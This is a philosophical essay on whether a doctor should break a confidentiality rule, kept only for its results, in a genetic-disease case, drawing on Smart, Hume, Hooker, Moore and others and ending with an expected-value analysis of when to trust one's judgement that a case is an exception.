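# Keeping a rule for its results when breaking it is known to be better in this case

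## A rule kept for its results, and a case where breaking it does better

People follow many rules for their results. A doctor may keep her patients' secrets so that they will come to her early and speak freely. If that is her whole reason, she is following an instrumentally justified rule, one whose only justification, in the eyes of the person who follows it, is that following it tends to have good results. Such a rule can have exceptions, and sooner or later a thoughtful person will see a case in which breaking her rule would do more good than keeping it. What she should do then, and whether she can go on keeping the rule after seeing this, are questions for moral philosophy and for the theory of practical reason, the study of how people ought to decide and act. George Berkeley gave an early answer in 1712. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*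 (2003), he held that the good of mankind should guide whoever frames the rules, and that everyone should then act directly on the rules.

Duncan and Newson (2006), in *Clinical Genetics and the Problem With Unqualified Confidentiality*, describe a case that challenges this answer. Steve and Jenny separated ten years ago but still see the same doctor. Steve has just learned that he has familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease in which small polyps grow in the bowel and become cancerous if untreated. His sixteen-year-old daughter, Kate, has a 50% chance of carrying the same mutation. She does not know this, and Steve does not plan to tell her. If she knew, she could take a genetic test and begin yearly screening if the result was positive.

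Suppose that the doctor has never broken a confidence, and that her only reason is the bioethicist Kenneth Kipnis's argument for absolute medical secrecy. According to Duncan and Newson, Kipnis argues that patients who fear disclosure stay away, and that a doctor cannot persuade a man to warn his family if she never meets him, so strict secrecy prevents more harm than any looser policy. The doctor accepts this argument, but she also believes that one telephone call to Kate would do more good than silence. Like her, almost half of genetic counsellors and 60% of clinical geneticists in studies cited by Duncan and Newson had had a patient who refused to notify a relative at risk.

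### Four conditions and three questions

The problem arises when four things are true together:

1. The rule's only justification is that following it tends to have good results.
2. The agent knows that it has no other justification.
3. Breaking the rule in this case would have better results than keeping it.
4. The agent knows that too.

The difficulty goes away if any one of these conditions is missing. If Steve has a right to secrecy whatever the results, the doctor has a reason for silence that Kate's danger does not cancel. If the doctor learned secrecy as a sacred tradition and never asked what it was for, thinking about its purpose will not lead her to break it. If silence would do better after all, the rule and the results agree. And if she has no idea that her case is unusual, she has no better guide than the rule. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) imagines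 a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 who saves a drowning stranger, who turns out to be Hitler. Smart considers the rescue wrong because letting Hitler drown would have had better results, but he would praise the rescuer, who had no time to work this out and whose readiness to save lives usually does good. The rescuer did not face the doctor's problem, because he did not know that his case was unusual.

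Some defenders of secrecy avoid the problem by denying that a breach would do better. In *Professional Secrecy*, Hawthorne (1919) answered a writer who wanted doctors to warn the future spouse of a patient with venereal disease. He argued that secrecy serves the public interest "on the wide scale", and that anyone about to marry could demand a certificate of health. On his view, asking would achieve as much as a breach, with less harm. That may be a good reply about engaged couples, but it does not help Kate, who cannot ask about a disease she has no reason to suspect.

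Another option is to change the rule. Duncan and Newson propose a qualified confidentiality in clinical genetics, under which the doctor would normally tell Kate. They argue that patients would not stay away, since people already use genetics services where staff may share their information. This evidence is weak, because they also report that breaches to warn relatives are very rare, so patients have had little to fear. But the same problem would arise even under an excellent new rule. A doctor can learn and apply only a fairly short rule, so she will one day meet a case that it fits badly.

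The question of whether the doctor can keep her rule could mean whether she ought to break it, whether she is able to keep it knowing that breaking it would do better, without reasoning her way out, or whether she will still be someone who keeps it next month and in ten years. These questions can have different answers. In another of Smart's examples, he has promised a friend, dying on a desert island, to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue he decides that a hospital would do more good with the money. Smart concludes that he ought to give it to the hospital, but adds that he is "pretty sure" that in practice he would keep the promise. By his own account, he ought to break the rule but is able to keep it. Other people have excellent reasons to stay silent but are unable to. And a doctor who stays silent this time only because the telephone line was busy has not shown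 whether she would stay silent next time.

### Two senses of "better in this case"

When the doctor judges that telling Kate would be better, she may be counting only the results for the people whom the secret concerns: Kate's chance of screening, the same chance for her younger brother and sister, Steve's anger. This is the narrow sense. In the full sense she also counts what the breach itself does, both to other people's trust and to her own disposition to keep secrets. Let *g* be the gain in the narrow sense, *t* the loss through damaged trust and *d* the loss through damage to her disposition. Breaking the rule is better in the narrow sense if *g* is more than zero. It is better in the full sense only if

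*g* > *t* + *d*.

Smart makes this calculation, without the letters, for the desert-island promise. The hospital can do much more with the money than the jockey club, so *g* is large. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it cannot weaken general faith in promises, and *t* is zero. The remaining loss, *d*, is a slight weakening of his character as a promise-keeper, together with the strain of lying whenever somebody asks what the dying man wanted. Smart thinks that giving the money to the hospital is still better. Secrecy can prevent *t* but not *d*, because the agent always knows what she has done. The doctor cannot count on secrecy, since Steve will probably guess who told Kate, and he may tell other patients.

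It is easy to overestimate *t*, which should include only the harm that this one telephone call does to medical secrecy, not the whole value of the practice. Smart borrows a relevant distinction from the philosopher A. K. Stout. A person who objects "But suppose everyone did the same" may mean that this breach will cause others to follow, which is a real effect and belongs in the sum. Or she may mean that it would be terrible if everyone did the same, whether or not anyone will. That is not an effect of the breach, so even the full sense of "better" leaves it out. The other loss, *d*, is usually small for a single act, though Peter Railton (1984) allows for rare cases in which one exception would completely undermine a valuable disposition.

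Counting these losses makes cases like the doctor's rarer. Smart expects that someone who weighs the less obvious effects will seldom decide to break a good rule. But *t* and *d* need not add up to more than *g*, and when they don't, the problem remains.

### The mistaken exception, temptation and the true exception

A mistaken exception is a case in which the agent wrongly believes that breaking the rule would do better. Smart describes an unhappily married man who is deciding whether to divorce. He will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children and to the general faith in marriage vows. These errors lead him to conclude that divorce would do better, and he may never discover them.

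When a person is tempted, pressure or desire shifts their judgement towards breaking the rule, and their judgement shifts back afterwards. Suppose a doctor's patient has told her about an affair that is now over. His wife, also her patient, sits in the surgery in tears and asks what is wrong with him. For ten minutes the doctor thinks telling the wife is plainly best. That morning the doctor thought it would wreck a marriage for nothing, and by evening she thinks so again.

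Temptation and a mistaken exception can be hard to tell apart. Smart and Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism*, describe a man who has informally promised to take the worse paid of two jobs. He may deceive himself, playing down the loss of confidence that a broken promise would cause and exaggerating the good he could do in the better paid post. If he holds this view only while the offer is open, he is under temptation. If he would defend the same miscalculation a year later, he has made a mistaken exception. The difference matters for the remedy, since only the first man has a better judgement of his own to return to.

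A true exception is a case in which breaking the rule would do better, counting all the effects, and the agent knows it. All four conditions hold only in such a case. Kate's case is one if the doctor has allowed for distrust among her patients and the effect on herself, and telling Kate would still do better. How often anyone can know this is open to dispute.

At the moment of decision, however, the doctor thinks in all three cases that breaking the rule would do better. Any device meant to hold a rule in place therefore needs testing against all three. For example, a habit of distrusting her own calculations might save her from a mistaken exception but also keep her silent while Kate goes without screening.

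### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Consequentialists assess acts, rules and practices solely by the goodness of their consequences. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count only welfare. Consequentialists disagree about what makes an act right (the criterion of rightness). Act consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available act has better consequences. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it accords with the rules whose general acceptance has the best consequences. Smart calls the utilitarian versions of these views "extreme" and "restricted" utilitarianism. If strict medical secrecy is among the best rules, the rule consequentialist will judge that the doctor acts wrongly in telling Kate, even in a true exception, while the act consequentialist will judge that she acts rightly. Smart condemns the rule consequentialist's verdict as rule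 worship.

A decision procedure, by contrast, is the way an agent decides. An act consequentialist need not work out the consequences each time, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consequentialists almost never recommend doing so as a general practice. An agent often lacks the information she needs, and getting it may take more effort than the decision is worth. Even with the information, she may miscalculate because she is biased or hurried or because the calculation is complicated. And if people knew that everyone around them was deciding case by case, they might fear that others would lie or steal whenever they had convinced themselves it was justified. Hodgson, Hospers and Harsanyi argued that trust would break down in such a society, while Singer and Lewis argued that it would not. Still, most act consequentialists advise people to decide by familiar rules, and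 Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to a life with the best results but does not always calculate them when deciding.

This partly explains the doctor's policy. It gives her good reason not to search her files for secrets that would do more good if told. It gives her much less reason to keep such a secret once she has found it and seen what would follow from telling it. In a true exception, she has already done whatever was needed to get the information, she has made no mistake, and the results she has considered include any loss of trust. The encyclopedia reports the problem that critics of consequentialism see here. Suppose that the best decision procedure for an agent leads her to one act, while a different act would have the best results. A theory that judges both procedures and acts by their consequences then seems to recommend that she use the procedure and also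 that she not do the act it selects.

Much depends on whether the doctor treats the rule as a rule of thumb or as binding. An agent uses a rule of thumb to save time or avoid error, and drops it when she has better information about the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* attributes this attitude to act utilitarians, who find rules useful as descriptions of what is generally right but insist on breaking them whenever that does more good. An agent follows a binding rule even when her own view of the case favours breaking it. A binding rule can still have exceptions. If a doctor treats "keep every secret unless a court orders otherwise" as binding, she does not break it when she obeys the court. On most days nobody could tell from her conduct which kind of rule she was following, since she would keep her patients' secrets either way, but her conduct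 in Kate's case would show it.

### Hume's sensible knave

David Hume set out a selfish version of the problem in section IX of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He had been arguing that a virtuous life is also in a person's own interest, and he admitted one possible gap in the argument concerning justice, by which he meant chiefly respect for property and keeping faith. A "sensible knave" may agree that society could not last without justice and that honesty is generally the best policy, but also notice that a particular theft or breach of faith would add a good deal to his fortune without doing society considerable damage. On this view, the wisest man is one who "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

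Hume concedes that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that satisfies him. He still replies that honest people feel an aversion to treachery too strong for any profit to outweigh, and that they value peace of mind and a clear conscience. He adds that knaves are often caught, because they plan to cheat moderately and in secret but go too far when a tempting occasion comes, and then nobody trusts them again. Even a knave who is never caught, in Hume's view, has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

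These replies do not all apply to the same case. The point about knaves who overreach concerns temptation and mistaken exceptions, since a man who plans to take only the safe exceptions will probably take some of the others too. This argument appeals to self-interest, so it can move even a knave, but it does not work against a true exception, where the knave has judged correctly and will not be caught. There Hume can appeal only to the honest man's aversion and his pleasure in his own integrity, which matter only to someone who already cares about honesty for more than its profits. Hume more or less grants this when he observes that a man who feels no such reluctance has lost "a considerable motive to virtue".

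The knave keeps the gain and leaves other people to bear the loss, so one can at least complain to him on their behalf. The doctor has considered the effects on everyone, including Steve and her future patients, and has nothing to gain for herself. The honest man's good feelings settle the matter for him, but hers conflict, because she dislikes both betraying Steve and leaving Kate in danger. Wanting a clear conscience will not reliably keep her to the rule either, since she may be more troubled by having said nothing.

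Hume's first appendix provides the basis for her version of the problem. He writes that each act of benevolence is useful, but that single acts of justice are often harmful in their "first and immediate tendency", and society benefits only because many people observe the general rule together. The knave can conclude that a practice resting on so many people will survive his cheating. A benevolent person can draw the same conclusion for a better motive. If the benefit comes from what thousands of doctors do, her single breach will take very little away from it, while the harm that her silence does to Kate is large and certain enough to act on.

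## Smart's charge of rule worship

Smart would side with a doctor who wants to telephone Kate. He writes for "good hearted and benevolent people" and hopes that they will give up most of their superstitious moral beliefs once they have cleared up a logical confusion. He counts among these superstitions the belief that a person should keep a useful rule even when she knows that breaking it would do more good.

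### A rule that works 99 times out of 100

Smart's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that acting on a rule R gives the best possible results in 99% of cases.
2. R is then a very good rule of thumb. Someone who has no time to assess a case, or cannot assess it impartially, should bet on R.
3. Now suppose that an agent has worked out the consequences in one particular case. She has perfect faith in the impartiality of her calculations, and she knows that breaking R will have better results than keeping it.
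4. If she keeps R anyway, she allows avoidable misery for the sake of the rule. She has made R into "a sort of idol".

The 99% figure gives the agent a good reason to follow R as long as she knows nothing else about her case. Once she knows how this case will turn out, the figure gives her no further reason to follow R.

In his half of Smart and Williams, Smart shortens the argument to a question. A rule utilitarian presumably favours his rules because he cares about human happiness, so why should he keep one when he knows that breaking it would do more good? Smart dismisses as irrelevant the answers that the rule is best in most cases and that it would be better for everybody to keep it than for nobody to. Against the second answer, he points out that some people may keep the rule while others do not.

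Smart supposes that the agent knows breaking the rule would be better, which excludes mistaken exceptions because nobody can know something false. His other condition, perfect faith in one's own impartiality, is much weaker. The man who wants the better paid job may also have that faith, at least while he can still take the job. So the argument applies only to true exceptions, and an agent who feels sure that she is in one may be wrong.

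### The almanac and the cricketers

John Stuart Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, a book of tables from which sailors can find their position without doing the astronomy. Smart thinks the comparison is misleading, because the real almanac always agrees with the full calculation, whereas moral rules have exceptions. He therefore imagines that the sun, moon and planets occasionally behave irregularly. The almanac now gives a ship's correct position only 99% of the time, while a long calculation from the original data gives it every time. Sailors with no time to calculate would sensibly use the tables. But a navigator who did the calculation, found that it disagreed with the tables and still steered by them would be foolish. Smart also imagines a crew who revere their almanac so much that they throw overboard anyone who mentions calculating.

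Smart allows that a navigator who is likely enough to make mistakes should stay with the almanac. Suppose the almanac is right 99% of the time, its errors are independent of the navigator's, and one of the two is right whenever they disagree. The navigator should then prefer his own result only if he calculates correctly more than 99% of the time. Smart gives no figures for how reliably people judge moral exceptions.

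Smart also mocks the idea that an act could be right because it belongs to a class of acts that usually turn out best. He compares this to picking a man to play cricket for Australia because all his brothers have played, or filling the whole team with the Harvey family because they would be better than any other family. A selector who has never seen the youngest brother bat might reasonably take the family record as a sign of talent, but she would have no reason to rely on it after watching him fail all season.

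The two cases differ in that patients rely on doctors to keep secrets, whereas nobody relies on selectors to pick brothers. Smart would count this reliance as part of *t*, the loss through damaged trust.

### What Smart concedes to rules

Smart accepts the usual reasons for deciding by ordinary moral rules. Haste, bias and errors in calculation are reasons to distrust a judgement that the case is an exception. Damage to trust and character counts among the bad results of breaking a rule, so it makes true exceptions rarer. He thinks an act utilitarian will normally give "decisive importance" to the damage to trust. But if breaking the rule would still have better results after an agent has allowed for all of this, Smart sees no reason to keep it.

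*Objections to Rule Consequentialism* (2022), a blog post, suggests that people, especially non-specialists, often accept rule consequentialism because they sense that we do better by following reliable rules than by calculating case by case. The post objects that this is no reason to make rules the criterion of rightness. Smart could accept everything these people believe about the dangers of calculating.

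One of Smart's examples, which he takes from Stout, is less clear-cut. In hot weather, an edict forbids people to water their gardens. A gardener reasons that most people will obey and that the little water he uses will make no difference, so he waters his flowers, which please various people. Smart first replies that the gardener will usually be caught, since one green garden among brown ones has only one explanation, and that the breach weakens respect for the law. To remove these effects, he then supposes that the flowers grow in a secluded corner and that the gardener gives them anonymously to a home for old ladies. Even so, the gardener will find it hard to urge other people to obey the edict, and Smart thinks the harm from this may be as great as the old ladies' pleasure. He concludes that there are two sides to the question. When the gain *g* is only a few vases of flowers, even a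 small *d*, the damage to the gardener's own disposition, may outweigh it.

Smart adds that in a society of act utilitarians nobody would water their flowers, because whatever is rational for one gardener is rational for all. This doesn't follow, because if nobody else waters, one person watering in secret again does no harm, so each gardener has the same reason to start. In 1973 Smart separately discussed this kind of circularity, in which what each person should do depends on what the others do.

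He also tries to work out such a case with numbers. Four act utilitarians, each with a train to catch, drive towards a crossroads in a country without traffic rules. If one drives on and the others stop, humanity gains *m* points. If two or more drive on, they crash, and humanity loses *n* points for each driver in the crash. Suppose that drivers get into the habit of stopping, and that each will keep to it with probability *p*. Smart says that one driver should then try driving on if

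*m* > 3*n*(1 − *p*).

By his own figures, a crash between two cars is a loss of 2*n*, so when *p* is close to 1 the right-hand side should be about twice as large. He later wrote that the 1956 printing "contains bad errors" and referred readers to a corrected version. With either formula, the more reliably other people keep to the habit, the smaller the gain that justifies breaking it. Smart expects the drivers to play safe anyway, since catching a train matters much less than avoiding a crash. The possible gain in the doctor's case is much larger.

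### Blaming someone for a right act

Smart thinks that if a note in a bottle revealed the desert-island promise, people would be right to condemn the man who broke it by giving the money to the hospital, even though giving it was the rational thing to do. Smart relies here on a distinction, which he credits to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, between the utility of an act and the utility of praising it. Praise and blame have consequences of their own. People should condemn the promise-breaker because doing so discourages a disposition that usually does harm, and they should praise Hitler's rescuer for the same kind of reason.

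A medical council that followed Smart might therefore punish the doctor for telephoning Kate while privately agreeing that the call was right. The threat of punishment would give the doctor another reason to stay silent, at least if she cared about her career. But if she knew the council's private view, she could accept the punishment as a consequence of doing right. Brad Hooker, a defender of rule consequentialism who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory, describes a similar result as paradoxical, since a moral theory calls for blaming someone who intentionally did what the theory required. He notes that some consequentialists have replied to this objection.

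### What Smart would actually do

Smart would probably keep the island promise himself, but he does not think this matters to his argument. He writes that this is a fact about his moral habits, and he is discussing what he ought to do. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites his habits as evidence that he ought to keep the promise.

Smart's argument rests on premises about the results of keeping and breaking a rule. These may support a conclusion about what someone ought to do, but not about whether a person who accepts the argument is able to keep the rule. For that, Smart would need a further premise about psychology, for instance that people cannot go on acting against their own view of what is best. His guess about himself is evidence against that premise, but weak evidence, because it is one philosopher's prediction about an imaginary case.

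He bases the guess on the strain of lying about the dying man's wishes, which he would hate because he habitually tells the truth. His habit of telling the truth thus supports his habit of keeping promises. The doctor may have no such support, because a truthful person could find it just as hard to chat with Kate about her plans for next year without mentioning the disease.

### How a code of rules can turn back into act consequentialism

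Smart ends his 1956 article by explaining why rule consequentialists cannot escape the charge of idolatry by adding "act for the best" to their rules. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had held that when two rules conflict, people may argue the case on its merits. "Act for the best" conflicts with "keep your patients' secrets" whenever keeping a secret is not for the best. The doctor may then decide Kate's case on its merits, as an act consequentialist would. She may do the same in every other case where act and rule consequentialism might have disagreed, so the rule about secrets no longer makes any difference.

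David Lyons argued in 1965 that whenever breaking a rule would have the best results, a rule consequentialist has evidence that adding an exception would improve the rule. "Keep secrets" becomes "keep secrets, except when a patient refuses to warn a relative who is at risk of a treatable inherited disease". After enough of these amendments, the code will require exactly the same acts as act consequentialism. Smart went further in 1973, suggesting that because nobody can list every exception in advance, an adequate code would have to consist of a single rule, "maximize probable benefit".

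Hooker replies that the best codes are those whose teaching and acceptance would do the most good, and that a code with endless exceptions would do badly by this standard. People would be tempted to think an exception applied whenever it suited them, and would trust each other less. The code would also be very hard to learn. Hooker imagines a simple code A that would be worth *n* once people had accepted it, and a more complicated code B that would be worth *n* + 5. If the burden of teaching is 1 for A and 7 for B, then A is worth *n* − 1 overall and B only *n* − 2. Code A is better, even though people who follow it will sometimes do less good than they could.

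Woodard (2008) thinks Hooker has answered this objection "decisively". Hooker does show that rule consequentialism need not require the same acts as act consequentialism. But his calculation is about which code to teach, and the doctor has already learned hers. She can telephone Kate without anyone memorising a longer rule. A medical school may have an excellent reason to teach strict secrecy even though this doctor has an excellent reason to break it. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander calls this mismatch "the gap".

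### Rawls on practices

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls argued that some rules define a practice instead of summarising what has usually worked. A chess player who moves her rook diagonally to make the game more exciting has stopped playing chess, so she has not made a justified exception to its rules. Rawls treats promising as similar. In *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously* (2019), Woodard reads him as claiming that the practice specifically excludes making an exception to promote the good, and considers this an exaggeration.

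Rawls is right that a practice can lose its point if people reserve the right to calculate. If the doctor had told Steve that she would keep his secret unless she found that telling would do more good, she would have offered him very little. His point explains what she agreed to do, but not why she should do it now. She can admit that telephoning Kate would be a breach of confidence that no exception excuses, and still believe that the breach would do more good. If she takes part in the practice only because of its results, defining the practice more exactly gives her no new reason to follow it.

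Smart makes a similar point about driving on the left, a rule that people seem to follow simply because it is the rule. He imagines a country of "super-anarchists" who always do the opposite of what they are told. A visitor who knew that the rule was to keep left should drive on the right. He concludes that the rule is useful to a driver because it helps her predict what other people will do. Similarly, the doctor can learn from the rule of secrecy that Steve expects her silence, and then include his expectation in her calculation.

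### Hooker on the commitment to maximise the good

Other critics call rule consequentialism incoherent because, they say, it rests on a commitment to doing the most good, yet forbids some acts that would do the most good. Hooker replies that the theory need not include this commitment, and that a person can accept the theory without having it. The theory consists of two claims: people should select rules solely by their consequences, and those rules determine which kinds of act are wrong. A person who accepts it may want above all to do what is impartially defensible. If she believes that following impartially justified rules is impartially defensible, and that rule consequentialism gives the best account of which rules those are, she can consistently keep a rule even when breaking it would do more good.

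Such a person does not have the doctor's problem. She judges rules by their results but follows them because she wants to act in a way she can defend impartially, whereas the doctor's only reason for following a rule is its results. Hooker concedes that his defence seems weaker if the argument for rule consequentialism starts from a commitment to judging things by their consequences, as the doctor's does. The doctor could adopt the outlook of Hooker's person, but if her only reason were that people with this outlook do more good, Smart could ask her the same question about the outlook that he asked about the rule.

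Hooker has a separate answer to the charge of rule worship. He argues that the best code would include a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. Someone who has promised to return a chainsaw, for example, should break the promise if the chainsaw's owner has become murderous. The disaster rule applies only when far more good is at stake, so the theory does not turn back into act consequentialism. In the terms used earlier, an act consequentialist breaks a rule whenever *g* − (*t* + *d*) is more than zero. Hooker would have people break it only when this figure is above some threshold *D*, which is higher for more serious kinds of wrongdoing.

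Kate's risk of cancer may well exceed the threshold, in which case Hooker and Smart would both have the doctor make the call. They still disagree about every case in which breaking a rule would do more good without preventing a disaster. Smart's original complaint was about "some avoidable misery", which need not be a disaster.

Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, looks more closely at where the threshold falls. He imagines a series of cases in which a person can prevent some harm, tiny in the first case and disastrous in the last, only by breaking a promise to celebrate a friend's birthday. Woodard argues that in every case the person has a reason to keep the promise and a reason to prevent the harm, and that the rule about disasters marks the cases in which the second reason is weightier. Rule consequentialists, he suggests, can explain why there is always a reason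 to keep the promise by pointing out that a code that requires people to keep promises would have better consequences than one that doesn't. This describes well how torn the doctor feels, but she could still ask why a fact about the best code should count in favour of her silence today, when she knows that her silence will do harm.

### Copp on the point of morality

Copp (2020), in *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted*, argues that rule consequentialism can meet Smart's objection only if its defenders reconceive it. He proposes treating it as a "second-order" theory, based on a view about the nature and point of morality, rather than as fundamentally a rival to act consequentialism, deontology (which rests morality on duties) or virtue theory. It may then offer a way to decide among them. For instance, if morality is a social practice with a purpose, people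 might reasonably judge whole codes by how well they serve that purpose and then judge acts by the code. Hooker shares Copp's conclusion but replies that such a view of morality itself needs support from the moral judgements that people accept after reflection.

On Copp's approach, it is not odd to care about results when choosing a code and then ignore them when judging an act, because the two activities answer different questions. Smart, however, had anticipated this kind of reply. He writes that an opponent who wants to use the word "morality" in a narrower sense "can have the word", because Smart's own question is what it would be most rational to do. Copp may persuade the doctor that telling Kate would be morally wrong, which gives the doctor a reason to stay silent if she cares about doing what is morally right for its own sake. But if she values morality only for what it achieves,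 she will want to know what it achieves in this case.

### Woodard on playing one's part

Woodard's 2019 book offers a reply that suits the doctor better, because it appeals to results, though not to the results of her own act. Consequentialists usually look for reasons for an act in the difference it would make. Woodard thinks a person may also have a "pattern-based" reason to do something, because it is her part in a good pattern of action. For example, a shopper about to buy the last gadget in stock may remember that children made it in dangerous conditions. If she refuses, the next person in the queue will buy it, so her refusal will make no difference. She may still think "I want no part in that", and Woodard takes this thought seriously.

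If Woodard is right, Smart is wrong to deny that an act's belonging to a generally beneficial class could be a reason for doing it. The doctor could say that doctors do a great deal of good by keeping their patients' secrets, and that she has a reason to stay silent because her silence is part of that pattern, even if one breach would do the pattern no harm. Since Woodard accepts both kinds of reason, she would still have a reason to telephone Kate, and would need to decide which reason was stronger.

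The first of two difficulties is that other people may refuse to play their parts. In one of Woodard's examples, war and disease would end forever if Wendy and Hans both pressed a button, but if only one of them pressed it, an innocent person would die for nothing. Hans is unwilling, so it would be absurd for Wendy to press. Yet the pattern in which they both press is so valuable that her reason to play her part in it might seem to outweigh the death. Woodard used to think that a pattern could give people reasons even if others would not cooperate. He now requires at least some chance that the pattern will come about, having been persuaded by an argument of Alexander Dietz's. The doctor's case easily meets this condition, since most doctors do keep secrets.

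The second difficulty affects the doctor directly. In one possible pattern, every other doctor keeps every secret and she keeps all of hers except Steve's. In a true exception this pattern has better results than the one in which she keeps them all, so she seems to have a stronger reason to play her part in it by picking up the telephone. Woodard recognises this problem and suggests that perhaps only established practices can give people pattern-based reasons, and nobody has a practice of keeping all secrets except this one. But he admits that this restriction is probably too narrow, because people can also have reasons to start new practices, and that his only rationale for it is that it blocks the unwanted conclusion. The doctor needs a further rationale because she values the practice only for its results, and the pattern with one exception has better results.

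## How far to trust the judgement that a case is an exception

The argument so far has assumed that the doctor is right about Kate. G. E. Moore doubted that anyone in the doctor's position could rely on such a judgement. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that people should always keep a rule that is both generally useful and generally practised, even though keeping it sometimes does harm. The doctor could accept this argument and still value secrecy only for its results.

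### Moore's case for never breaking a useful rule

Moore grants that breaking an established rule will probably be best in some cases, since nobody can show that one kind of act always has better results than the alternatives. But if keeping the rule is useful in a large majority of cases, then breaking it in any particular case is probably wrong. A person could set this presumption aside only if her judgement about her own case were more reliable. Moore thinks it won't be, because people know too little about the effects of their acts and how good or bad those effects are. He adds that the question usually comes up only because the person strongly wants something that breaking the rule would bring her, and this desire biases her judgement. Smart also saw bias as a reason for distrust, but Moore's conclusion is much stronger. He writes that we may be sure there are exceptions, but "we can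 never know which those cases are", and so we ought never to break the rule.

Moore limits this advice to useful rules that people actually follow. He makes no universal recommendation about rules that would be useful only if people adopted them, or about rules that people follow but that do no good. Medical secrecy meets both conditions, at least if Kipnis is right about its usefulness, so Moore would tell the doctor not to telephone.

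The weak point is the step from "the judgement that this case is an exception is probably wrong" to "never act on it". A smoke alarm may go off for burnt toast nine times out of ten, and people should still get out of bed for it, because getting up for nothing is a small nuisance and sleeping through a fire can kill them. Whether to act on an alarm depends on how rare fires are, how often the alarm detects a real fire, how often it goes off without one, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

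### When a judgement is good enough to act on

Living Economics' *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* summarises a 1983 article of the same name, in which the economist Ronald Heiner proposed a "reliability condition". Under this condition, people benefit from responding to a special kind of case only if they can recognise such cases reliably enough. Those who can't will do better by following a rule, which makes their behaviour predictable.

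A condition of this kind follows from adding up expected gains and losses. Call a case *exceptional* if breaking the rule would do better, all effects counted, whether or not anybody knows it (so not every exceptional case is a true exception), and *ordinary* if it would not. Let

- *e* be the share of cases that are exceptional;
- *h* be the agent's hit rate, the probability that she judges an exceptional case to be exceptional;
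- *f* be her false-alarm rate, the probability that she judges an ordinary case to be exceptional;
- *G* be the gain from breaking the rule in an exceptional case;
- *L* be the loss from breaking it in an ordinary case.

Both *G* and *L* include any effects on trust and on the agent's own disposition. Now compare a person who always keeps the rule with one who breaks it whenever she judges a case to be exceptional. The second person gains *G* in a share *eh* of all cases, and loses *L* in a share (1 − *e*)*f*. In every other case the two act alike. Breaking the rule on her own judgement therefore does better on average only if

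*ehG* > (1 − *e*)*fL*,

or, dividing both sides by *efG*,

*h*/*f* > (*L*/*G*) × ((1 − *e*)/*e*).

The left-hand side measures how well she can tell exceptional cases from ordinary ones. The right-hand side is the standard she has to meet, which is higher when mistakes do more harm and when exceptional cases are rarer.

Suppose that one secret in 100 is exceptional, that the doctor recognises 90% of these, and that her false-alarm rate is 5%. These figures are invented, but they describe somebody with rather good judgement. Over 10,000 cases she would judge as follows:

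| | Exceptional cases | Ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| She judges the case exceptional | 90 | 495 |
| She judges the case ordinary | 10 | 9,405 |

The doctor thinks she has found an exception 585 times. She is right 90 times, or about 15% of the time, and the other 495 are mistaken exceptions. Ordinary cases are so common that even a small rate of error among them produces more than five mistakes for every correct judgement. If *G* and *L* are both one point, she gains 90 points by breaking the rule and loses 495, so she would have done better never to break it. Her ratio of *h* to *f* is 18, and it needs to be more than 99. With the same hit rate, she should trust her judgement only if her false-alarm rate is below about 0.9%. The same standard applies to Smart's navigator. The doctor classifies about 95% of all cases correctly, but a colleague who keeps every secret without thinking about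 it does what is best in 99% of them.

The result is different if the gain is ten times the loss. The 90 correct judgements then gain 900 points and the 495 mistakes still lose 495, so she ends up 405 points better off than if she never broke the rule, even though she still does harm in 85% of the cases in which she breaks it. Her ratio is still 18, but now it only needs to be more than 9.9. With these error rates, breaking the rule on her own judgement is worthwhile if the gain is more than five and a half times the loss.

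Moore overlooks this because he compares only probabilities. He could reply that the doctor also misjudges how much is at stake. That is a fair point, since *G* has to be the real gain and not the gain she imagines while frightened for Kate. But it is a reason to raise the threshold rather than abandon it. If she knows she tends to imagine gains twice as large as they are, she can make an exception only when the gain looks eleven times as large as the loss.

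She can also demand stronger evidence before she judges a case exceptional. Suppose that a stricter standard lets her recognise only 40% of exceptional cases but cuts her false-alarm rate to 0.2%. Over 10,000 cases she would break the rule about 60 times and be right in about 40 of them, so even with equal stakes she would do better than if she never broke it. Hooker's rule about disasters also has a high threshold, but his depends on which code it would be best for everyone to accept. The doctor's threshold depends on her own errors, and she could lower it if her judgement improved.

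How far the doctor should trust her judgement depends on which cases she counts. Perhaps fewer than one in 100 of all the secrets that patients tell their doctors would do more good if told, so Moore's presumption is strong for secrets in general. Among secrets about a treatable inherited disease, where a relative is at risk and has no way of finding out, the share might be one in two. At that rate Moore's presumption no longer applies, because exceptions are as common as ordinary cases and, if the stakes are equal, the doctor only needs a hit rate higher than her false-alarm rate.

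In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport went further and rejected applying such figures to individuals at all. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He was right that further details can change the estimate. But every case is unique when described in enough detail, so a person who wants an exception can always find a feature that sets her case apart. The doctor needs evidence that the features she has picked out affect the results.

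### People who override a good rule

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, gave a famous example of a detail that does matter. A formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. A broken leg is rare, easy to verify and obviously decisive, and nobody could write a formula that allowed for every such fact.

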